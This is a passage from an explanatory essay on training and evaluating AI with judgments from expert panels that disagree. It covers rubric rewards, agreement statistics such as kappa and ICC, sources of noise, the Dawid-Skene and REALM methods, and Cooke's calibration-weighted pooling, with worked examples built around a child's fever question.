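# Training AI on the judgments of expert panels that disagree

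## From a panel of experts to a training signal

AI developers use the judgments of human experts to train and test models. They depend on experts most for tasks with no answer key, such as answering a patient's question or assessing a business plan. A panel of experts judges samples of a model's output, and the developer turns those judgments into a *reference standard*, the judgments that count as correct in training or testing. The experts often disagree, and the developer must then decide what the model should learn from their judgments.

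### Tasks without an answer key

A computer can check some kinds of work on its own. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a program against a set of tests. Such checks suit reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and is adjusted to favour those that score well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is to extend this method to open-ended work, where quality depends on several criteria at once.

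Mental health is a hard case because no blood test can show whether a reply to a distressed person was good. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, point out that clinicians use biological measures mainly to rule out other explanations or to guide treatment. Whether a reply was good depends on the person's circumstances, the clinician's theory of therapy and effects that may take months to appear.

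Part of the trouble is that "good" covers two kinds of judgment. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, such as a criminal sentence, which have no true value. A physician reading a chatbot's answer about a feverish child makes both at once. The physician predicts whether the child will recover at home, which can be checked later, and evaluates whether the answer was cautious enough, which later events can't settle.

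Developers turn to experts because lay raters cannot tell sound clinical advice from advice that merely reads well. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* on behalf of Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluations from expert panels and so has an interest in the conclusion. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Medicine arguably meets both conditions. But physicians get feedback on their patients and very little on whether a chatbot's answer helped the person who read it, so the argument supports trusting their medical judgment more strongly than it supports trusting their grading of chatbots.

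The work has still become an industry. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports an analyst's estimate that the market is worth at least $17 billion. One firm, Mercor, works with tens of thousands of experts in fields including medicine, law and wine.

### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that her three-year-old has had a fever since yesterday, and asks whether to see a doctor. The chatbot explains how to keep the child comfortable, lists the warning signs that call for urgent care, and advises a visit if the fever lasts. Five physicians each read the exchange, and three judge the answer acceptable while two do not.

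The simplest thing a developer can ask experts for is a label, such as pass or fail. Developers also ask for ratings. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using five-point scales. Other developers ask for comparisons. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real work tasks, experts ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts can also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that someone else or another model uses to mark the response.

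Next the developer combines the judgments. A vote gives the *majority label*, here "pass", and discards the two dissents. A *soft label* keeps the shares, 60% pass and 40% fail. Under *adjudication*, the experts settle the case by discussion or a senior expert rules on it. Goldfarb and colleagues resolve disagreements in stages. A senior expert decides disputed items, but deep disagreements go to a larger group, which votes if it cannot agree. Every item ends up with one label, even if the experts disagreed about it.

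In fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples, the combined judgment becomes the *training target*, the output that training pushes the model towards. A developer might keep the answers that passed and train the model to imitate them. The fever answer, which passed three to two, then influences the model as much as one that all five physicians approved.

A *reward model* is trained on human judgments to score another model's outputs, and those scores are the signal for training that other model. It usually learns from comparisons. The standard method gives each answer a score and sets the probability that an expert prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If the five physicians had preferred one answer to another by three to two, and the developer had entered all five comparisons, the best-fitting probability would be 0.6, or a score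 gap of about 0.4. If the developer had entered only the majority's preference, training would keep widening the gap without any such limit.

A rubric can serve as the reward directly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic check. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues write out, a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

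reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

A rubric for the fever question might have four criteria: the answer should list warning signs (essential, weight 1.0), ask for the child's temperature (important, 0.7), use plain words (optional, 0.3) and avoid recommending unsafe medicines (a pitfall, 0.9). Gunjal and colleagues gave these weights to the four categories. If the chatbot's answer does everything except ask for the temperature, its reward is 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. If the physicians who wrote the rubric had considered that question essential, the reward would be 0.69, and if they had left it out, the reward would be 1. Disagreement among experts about what makes a good answer can therefore change what the model learns, even if no one votes on the answer.

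Experts do not have to write the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues mostly used rubrics that language models had drafted from reference answers. On 1,000 held-out medical prompts, a model trained with these rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for physician-written rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics drafted without a reference answer. On this one test, a language model could draft criteria about as well as physicians if it had a good answer to work from.

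The last use of the panel's judgments is to score a finished model on a test. Testing produces more responses than experts can mark, and training produces even more. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from sets of about 20,000 prompts, so a single pass through one set would require about 320,000 marks. Developers therefore build an *automated grader*, a language model that marks outputs in place of the experts, using whatever standard they settled on. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

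### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs of judgments that match. The five physicians' judgments form ten pairs. The three who passed the answer make three matching pairs and the two who failed it make one, so raw agreement on this answer is 4 in 10, or 40%. A 60% majority vote can therefore make the panel seem to agree more than it does.

Raw agreement flatters a panel when one verdict is common, because two raters who both pass nearly everything will match often without looking. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for two raters, removes the part that chance would produce:

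kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement that chance would give, and less than 0 for anything worse. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, supply real numbers from HealthBench, a large set of health conversations in which physicians marked chatbot responses against set criteria. The physicians gave a pass in 77% of their judgments and split on 22.5% of cases. Two raters who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree whenever one passed and the other failed, which happens in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. Observed disagreement is therefore 0.225 / 0.354, or 64%, of what chance would produce, and chance-corrected agreement is about 0.36. That is a long way below the raw figure of 77.5%. (The result is approximate. About 6% of the cases had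 more than two graders, and Cohen's formula uses each rater's own pass rate where this calculation uses the pooled one.)

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. Raters who pass 95% of cases and disagree on 8% have a raw agreement of 92% but a kappa of only about 0.16. Experts in *GDPval* agreed less often, 71% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.42 if each comparison had two equally common outcomes, because chance agreement would then be 50%. Readers need the raw agreement, the kappa and the pass rate.

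For numerical ratings, researchers more often report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). In a common form it is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance).

The ICC is near 1 when the psychiatrists' scores vary mostly because some responses are better than others, and near 0 when they vary mostly with who did the scoring. Jafari and colleagues found values between 0.087 and 0.295, and cite 0.40 as the usual minimum. The abbreviation can be confusing because some researchers also compute an ICC for the raters, as Borgohain and Mariathas do for their physicians. A low value is good for that rater ICC, because it means the physicians were about equally strict.

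*Krippendorff's alpha* covers more situations because it works with any number of raters, with missing judgments, and with either categories or scales. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), the same form as the HealthBench calculation. On one factor the psychiatrists' alpha was −0.203. Careless marking would move alpha towards zero, so a clearly negative value suggests that the raters disagreed systematically, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it.

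None of these statistics measures whether a panel is right, since five physicians who all make the same mistake still agree perfectly. They also don't show why a panel is split.

### Error, missing information and differences of standards

The two physicians who failed the fever answer may have skimmed it and missed the list of warning signs. If so, they made an error that a second look would correct.

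The parent's message may instead have left out the child's temperature and whether the child was drinking, so the two dissenters pictured a sicker child than their colleagues did. Or the developer's instructions may not have explained whether "acceptable" meant safe or complete. In either case, the physicians answered slightly different questions and nobody made a mistake. A fuller case or a clearer instruction would resolve the disagreement.

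Or perhaps all five read the facts the same way, but the two dissenters think a chatbot should send every such parent to a clinic, while the other three think needless visits also do harm. This is a *difference of standards*, a disagreement that more information will not remove, because the experts hold different views of what a good answer is. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists and found one orientation that put safety first, another centred on keeping the person engaged, and another informed by culture.

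Researchers have also sorted the causes of disagreement by source. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) uses Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's division into ambiguous content, unclear guidelines and differences between annotators, the people who do the labelling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) similarly divides causes into data, task and annotator. Sorting them by remedy is more useful for choosing a training target. Better materials can resolve both ambiguous content and unclear guidelines, while "differences between annotators" covers both a physician who skimmed and one who has a considered objection, even though the two need different remedies.

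The vote is three to two in every version of the story, so the count cannot identify the cause. Asking the experts for their reasons helps, but less than one might hope. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to write down their criteria. They then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, and found that adding the written criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may be partly rationalisation. The method may also handle long descriptions badly, so the result is weak evidence about the experts, but it is still a reason to be cautious about treating their stated reasons as their actual ones.

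Goldfarb and colleagues make a similar distinction in practice. They treat persistent disagreement as a likely sign of a vague definition, which they rewrite, and reserve the term "reasonable pluralism" for cases where the experts simply differ.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer another way to sort the variation, by separating noise from bias. Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments" in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview about the book. Bias is the average error, the amount by which judgments miss in the same direction. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the correct answers by having many people judge the same cases independently and measuring how much their judgments vary. One investment firm that did this found that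 any two analysts' valuations of the same company differed by 44% on average.

*Level noise* is variation in general strictness. One physician fails 40% of all answers where her colleagues fail 20%. *Pattern noise* comes from individual reactions to particular cases, as with a physician of ordinary strictness who once missed a serious infection in a child and has been hard on fever advice ever since. *Occasion noise* comes from passing circumstances: late in a long session, a physician fails an answer that he would have passed in the morning. Put together,

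judgment = quality of the answer + the expert's strictness + the expert's reaction to this case + the effect of the day.

Kahneman and his co-authors count occasion noise as part of pattern noise in a broad sense and call the part that lasts "stable pattern noise". To separate the two, a researcher must show the same case to the same expert twice. Borgohain and Mariathas could not do this for HealthBench because no physician graded the same case twice. Where researchers have checked, occasion noise is not small. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

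These categories describe where judgments vary, not whether anyone made a mistake. A physician who would send every feverish child to a clinic adds level noise if she is that cautious about everything and pattern noise if she is cautious only about children. Her standard may be defensible in both cases. In Sibony's example, two doctors give different diagnoses, so at least one must be wrong. But treating the split over the fever answer as noise assumes that this question also has only one right answer, or that the developer needs one.

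### Five views of a divided panel

Researchers and developers draw at least five conclusions from a three-to-two split. Many treat the physicians' judgments as noisy measurements of one right answer, and estimate it by *independent aggregation*, which combines judgments that the experts gave without seeing one another's. Others would give more weight to physicians with good *calibration*, meaning that claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Advocates of *deliberation* want the five to see or discuss one another's judgments before giving their final ones. Perspectivists, whose work Xu and Jurgens survey, hold that the split is itself information that a model should learn. Some argue that the panel cannot settle which standard should apply, so someone has to choose a rule.

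## The view that experts are noisy measurements of one right answer

A patient either has pneumonia or does not, even if five physicians disagree about the chest X-ray. People who treat experts as noisy measurements start from cases like this one. They see each physician's reading as a measurement of a fact, like a reading from an imprecise thermometer, so when the panel splits, some of the readings are wrong. They think the developer should estimate the fact and train the model on the estimate.

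The view fits a lot of expert work. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) came out of work on software to detect cancer in medical images. Only a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is cancerous, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so developers often use radiologists' opinions instead. There is a right answer, and the panel gets near it without a biopsy. The predictive part of the fever question also has a right answer that a panel can approximate.

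### Why independent errors cancel

The mathematical case goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member of a panel is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If five experts are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

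10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

Five such experts get 84% of cases right by majority vote, and fifteen get 95%. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each expert is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

Correlated errors weaken the result quickly. Suppose that in half of all cases the five experts rely on the same rule of thumb and so give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, and the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.837, or 77%, of cases, and adding experts cannot raise that above 85%.

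Misleading cases are a worse problem for majority voting. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on ordinary cases, but one case in five has a deceptive feature, and on those each expert is right only 30% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is right on 94% of the ordinary cases but only 16% of the deceptive ones, where a single expert would do better.

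Errors can cancel during training too, even when each case has only one label. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits after replacing some of the correct training labels with random wrong ones. The network misread 1.01% of test digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. It could still learn the pattern because the wrong labels were scattered over nine digits while the right ones all agreed. However, it needed much more data, since 60,000 labels that were 80% wrong were about as useful as 1,000 correct ones. Guan and colleagues add that the errors must be random. If every physician on a panel overrates the danger of fever, the model will learn to overrate it too.

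### The Dawid-Skene model

A vote gives a careful expert and a careless one equal weight. A developer who knew each expert's error rates could do better, but measuring those rates seems to require knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the error rates and the right answers together.

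Their model assumes that every case has a hidden true label and every expert has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that expert gives each answer for each true label. For pass-or-fail judgments, two numbers are enough to fill in the matrix, the share of good cases the expert passes and the share of bad cases she passes. The model also includes the prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are good. Its key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that experts' answers are independent once the true label is fixed.

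A common way to start is to take the vote shares as provisional probabilities, so a fever answer that passed three to two starts out 60% likely to be good. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate the experts.** Work out each expert's confusion matrix as if the current probabilities were correct. When an expert passes an answer that is 60% likely to be good, that adds 0.6 to her tally of good answers passed and 0.4 to her tally of bad answers passed. The average of the probabilities gives the prevalence.
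2. **Estimate the answers.** Use those confusion matrices to recalculate how likely each answer is to be good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label is proportional to its prevalence multiplied by the chance, for each expert in turn, that she would have voted as she did if that label were the true one.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing much. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation (EM). Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it without being the best overall. Raykar and colleagues therefore suggest running it from several starting points.

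In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) applied the same model to a real panel. Three radiologists had independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining of the lungs. By majority vote, 4.5% of the men had it, while the model estimated 5.4%. The model also estimated that the three radiologists missed about 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases, and that the second raised false alarms about three times as often as the others. A majority vote records a man as healthy if only one radiologist marked him positive, but by Bayes' rule these estimates imply that he had about a 27% chance of having the condition if that was the first radiologist, and about 6% if it was the second.

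### When the model overrules the majority

The model can also reach the opposite conclusion from the majority of experts. Suppose two lenient experts each say yes to 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, while a strict expert says yes to 80% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If the two lenient experts say yes to an answer and the strict one says no, the model can still classify the answer as bad.

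If the answer is good, the chance of these votes is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.1805. If it is bad, the chance is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.342. If half of all answers are good, the probability that this one is good is

0.1805 / (0.1805 + 0.342) ≈ 0.35.

The model therefore labels the answer bad, against a two-to-one vote. The reason is clearer from what each vote does to the odds.

| Expert | Yes to good answers | Yes to bad answers | A yes multiplies the odds of "good" by | A no multiplies them by |
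|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 0.125 |
| Strict | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |

A yes from a lenient expert, who says yes to most things, is weak evidence. Two such answers together multiply the odds by only 2.5, while the strict expert's no divides them by almost 5. The model gives even more weight to a lenient expert's no, which is rare and divides the odds by 8.

The result also depends on how common good answers are overall. If more than about 65% of all answers were good, this one would be more likely good than bad given the same votes, and the majority's verdict would stand.

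### Strictness or accuracy

This arithmetic is correct only if all three experts share a standard and the strict expert applies it more accurately. Suppose instead that the experts have different standards, and only the strict one would send every feverish child to a clinic. The model would still sort the answers into the two groups that best explain the votes, and the developer would still call one group "good". But the groups might be answers that send the child to a clinic and answers that don't, and the developer couldn't tell this from the votes.

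A minority school can have the same problem. If four physicians share one standard and a fifth applies another, the model will probably estimate a high error rate for the fifth and discount her votes, just as it would if she were careless. Walter and Irwig warn that observers who seldom agree with the majority "may be using different criteria for their classification" and need not be less accurate. In their own example, they give three explanations for the second radiologist's results, all of which fit the data: he may have been less accurate, he may have used a different diagnostic strategy, or the other two may have made correlated errors.

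Defenders of the Dawid-Skene model can fairly reply that a simple majority vote also assumes one right answer, and adds the worse assumption that every expert is equally accurate. When a question has a factual answer, developers can also check some of the model's estimates against biopsies or later outcomes, or weight experts by their results on test questions with known answers.

The votes can sometimes also show that the model is wrong, depending on the size of the panel. Statisticians call parameters *identifiable* when only one set of values fits the data. With three experts and pass-or-fail votes, there are seven unknowns, two for each expert plus the prevalence. The votes can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. With two experts there would be five unknowns and only three independent numbers, so identifying the parameters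 requires at least three experts.

Three experts are enough only if their errors are independent given the true label and their error rates stay the same from case to case. Most of them must also do better than chance, as *Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification* (2017) sets out, because otherwise a solution with "good" and "bad" swapped fits the votes equally well. Dawid and Skene did not prove identifiability for their method. Later researchers proved it for special cases, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021).

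With exactly three experts, estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven numbers, leaving no data to test the assumptions. With a fourth expert, there are nine unknowns and fifteen numbers, so the model's fit can be tested. Two physicians who belong to the same school may agree more often than the model predicts, but the test can't show whether they share a standard or a mistake.

*Cultural consensus theory* avoids part of the problem by estimating what a group believes, whether or not the belief is true. It also estimates how well each member knows the group's beliefs. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced the theory in 1986 for anthropologists, who ask members of a community questions without knowing the community's answers.

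In the simplest version of this view, each expert either knows the shared answer or guesses. An expert's competence is the share of answers they know. After a correction for chance matches, the agreement between two experts equals the product of their competences. If three experts have corrected pairwise agreements of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, their competences must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two experts would give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three.

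The theory also includes a check that Dawid and Skene's model lacks. Before estimating any answers, the researcher tests whether a single pattern of agreement dominates the responses. If none does, the basic model does not apply, but later versions can estimate a separate set of answers for each subgroup. For a panel on fever advice, "what most of these physicians hold" describes the result more accurately than "the right answer". The developer still has to decide whether to train the AI on it.

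### Adding the difficulty and content of the case

The basic model treats every case as equally hard, which is plainly false. Raykar and colleagues note that nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their labels are correlated even when nobody copies anybody. In 2009 Jacob Whitehill and colleagues added a term for difficulty:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill × easiness)).

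An expert with a skill of 1 is right 88% of the time on a case with an easiness of 2, and 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. This accounts for experts who all do well on easy cases and struggle on hard ones, but not for deceptive cases, because an expert with positive skill always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Another drawback is that the identifiability of models with item difficulty is unclear, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation*.

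In the method of Raykar and colleagues, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) estimates the probability of cancer from the image. That estimate replaces the prevalence in the second step, and the classifier then trains on the updated probabilities. The label therefore depends on both the radiologists' error rates and the appearance of the lesion.

They tested this on 75 breast lesions that four radiologists had read and whose diagnoses were known from biopsy. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign lesion. Training on the majority label gave an AUC of 0.828, their method 0.879, and training on the biopsy results 0.909. The method closed more than half of the gap between training on the majority label and training on biopsy results, though 75 lesions is a small sample. In a larger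 test on mammograms, it almost matched training on biopsy results, but that test used simulated radiologists whose errors were independent by design.

Guan and colleagues went further and had the network predict each doctor's grades separately. The doctors graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same photograph again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Most of the doctors had graded only a small fraction of the 126,522 training photographs, and no photograph had grades from every doctor.

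The network processed each photograph once and then produced 31 predictions. Thirty simulated individual doctors who had each graded at least 1,000 images, and the last simulated all the other doctors as a group. In a second stage, Guan and colleagues learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor when averaging the predictions. They tested the method on 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had graded, discussing their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

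| Training method | Error on five grades |
|---|---|
| Average opinion of the doctors | 23.83% |
| Labels re-estimated with an EM method | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

The EM method, a descendant of Dawid and Skene's, barely improved on the plain average. Most of the gain came from training the network to predict each doctor's judgment separately, before any weighting. Guan and colleagues had expected this, because such a network receives more information from each photograph than one trained only on the average. Letting the weights vary with the image did not help further.

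The learned weights have the same weakness as the Dawid-Skene model. Training favoured doctors whose simulated opinions helped predict what other doctors had said, so a doctor with an unusual but correct standard could still receive less weight. Guan and colleagues did at least keep the test separate from the training by removing the three specialists' grades from the training data.

### Expertise estimates in language-model fine-tuning

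Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, brought this approach to the fine-tuning of language models. Each annotator has an expertise value between 0 and 1, and the method assumes that

probability of the annotator's label = expertise × the model's probability for that label + (1 − expertise) / number of possible labels.

This is the know-or-guess idea of cultural consensus theory, with the language model's prediction replacing the shared answer. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together. If an annotator's labels keep conflicting with what the model has learned from everyone else, her expertise value falls and her labels affect the model less. The method requires a record of who gave each label, but not of which labels are right. Unlike a vote or the Dawid-Skene model, it works when each item has only one label.

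Ghiasvand and colleagues used real and simulated annotators. The real annotators labelled four datasets. In three, crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, and whether film reviews were positive. In the fourth, trained raters identified emotions in Reddit comments. On the three crowd-worker datasets, REALM did best in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Its lead averaged 1.6 points when the model could use all the labels and was larger when each item had one label. In one comparison on personal attacks, REALM reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for Dawid-Skene labels and 84.9% for majority labels.

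For each dataset, Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the annotators who agreed most with the reference labels and those who agreed least. This favoured the method because it made the differences in reliability unusually large.

The simulated annotators answered multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and everyday reasoning. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same noisy labels in 152 of 162 set-ups, by 5.0 points on average. In the hardest set-up, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. Those two did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time on a four-choice question, though Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random".

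All three label every question, so this set-up breaks the assumption that most experts do better than chance, and the Dawid-Skene labels failed as a result. On one science test, the model trained on them had 19.4% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 56.6% for REALM. REALM probably did better because the language model already contained some knowledge relevant to the questions, so it didn't rely only on the annotators.

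The method handles fixed sets of labels but not free-form answers, and Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. It also estimates expertise poorly when there are only two possible labels, as in a pass-or-fail judgment on a fever answer. On a two-choice test, it estimated the expertise of the annotator who was right 90% of the time at 0.28.

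The trained raters of Reddit comments may be the best guide to how much a panel of physicians would gain from having each member's reliability estimated. Those raters were all of similar quality, and REALM's results on their data stayed within half a point of the best alternative. Licensed physicians probably resemble those raters more than a pool of the best and worst crowd workers. If so, estimating each physician's reliability would change little, and most of their disagreement would need another explanation.

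## The view that better-calibrated experts should count for more

Methods like Dawid and Skene's rate each expert by how her answers fit with everyone else's. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a more direct test, in which experts answer questions whose answers can be checked and those who do well get more weight. If two of the five physicians know much better than the others how feverish children fare, deciding by a three-to-two vote ignores that difference.

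Being an expert doesn't guarantee a good result on this test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 studies and found that fewer than one-third of the individual experts gave statistically accurate probabilities. Asking experts to pick the best among themselves may not help. Cooke and the volcanologist Willy Aspinall reported in 2013 that, in the few studies where experts had rated one another, the group's rankings were negatively correlated with performance.

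### Cooke's classical model

Analysts have used Cooke's *classical model* to estimate volcanic hazards, sea-level rise and the burden of food-borne disease. The model starts with *seed questions* from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. For a panel on fever advice, a seed question might be "Of the last 1,000 three-year-olds who came to this hospital after one day of fever, how many did the hospital admit?"

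The expert replies with three numbers, called quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. A physician might say 20, 50 and 110. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The *calibration score* tests whether the true values fall into the four intervals about as often as she implied. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula:

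statistic = 2 × number of seed questions × sum over the intervals of s × ln(s / p),

where s is the share of true values that fell in an interval and p is the probability the expert gave it. If her probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the statistic approximately follows a known distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom. The score is the resulting p-value, the probability that an expert with perfectly accurate probabilities would do at least this badly by chance. A score near zero means that her probabilities are probably wrong.

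An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges that tell the analyst almost nothing. The *information score* therefore rewards narrow ones. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score is

information = sum over the intervals of p × ln(p / r),

where r is the share of the range that the interval takes up. The analyst averages this over all the seed questions. It measures only how concentrated the expert's distribution is, so someone who is confidently wrong can score highly.

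Each expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the seed questions. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits this idea to Simon French. The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty, because with it an expert can maximise her expected long-run score only by stating what she believes. It often removes experts with good scores too. Cooke attributes this to the remaining experts already capturing what the removed experts would have added.

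### Two experts on ten seed questions

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions, and the true values fall into their intervals as follows.

| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Expert B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

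For Expert A, the statistic is

2 × 10 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45)] = 20 × (1.075 − 0.324) = 15.0.

For Expert B, the empty intervals add nothing, so the statistic is 20 × [2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45)] = 2.1. Expert A is badly overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside Expert A's 90% ranges, when only one should have. None fell outside Expert B's ranges, which happens to a perfectly calibrated expert about 35% of the time.

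Suppose that, on a range from 0 to 100, Expert A typically answers 40, 50 and 60, while Expert B answers 20, 50 and 80. Expert A's information score is 1.15 and Expert B's is 0.23. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives Expert A a weight of about 0.002 and Expert B about 0.125. After rescaling, Expert B has 98% of the weight, even though Expert A's answers were five times as informative. Cooke designed the model so that calibration would dominate. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands within one panel, while information scores seldom differ by much, so information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

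Such large differences in weight depend on a p-value that is correct only if the seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that they often aren't. If five seed questions are about hospital admissions in the same unusually mild winter, a physician may overestimate all five for the same reason, and the formula will count one surprise as five errors. In Calleo's simulations, the classical score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. For three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

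Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. By Calleo's calculation, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions. A developer who writes all the seed questions from one hospital's records could easily run into this limit.

### Combining the experts' probabilities

The analyst also needs a rule for combining the experts' probabilities. The classical model uses a *linear pool*, which is their weighted average. The main alternative is a *logarithmic pool*, which raises each probability to the power of its expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the weighted average of the logarithms of the odds.

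Suppose two physicians with equal weight estimate a feverish child's chance of having a serious bacterial infection at 2% and 40%. The linear pool gives (2% + 40%) / 2 = 21%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, √(0.0204 × 0.667) = 0.117, which is a probability of 10%. It favours the physician closer to certainty, which makes it risky for rare dangers. If the first physician had said 0% instead of 2%, the logarithmic pool would give 0% whatever the second physician thought, while the linear pool would still give 20%.

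Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, add that methods that concentrate probability where the experts agree tend to produce overconfidence. Averaging the experts' quantiles, a popular shortcut, does this even more than logarithmic pooling, and its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

Linear pooling can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a condition is present in half of all cases, and two physicians each conclude from separate evidence that it is 80% likely in this one. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Together they have enough to multiply the odds by 16, which is a probability of 94%, but the average is still 80%. *Extremizing* corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability away from 50%:

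extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a, with a greater than 1.

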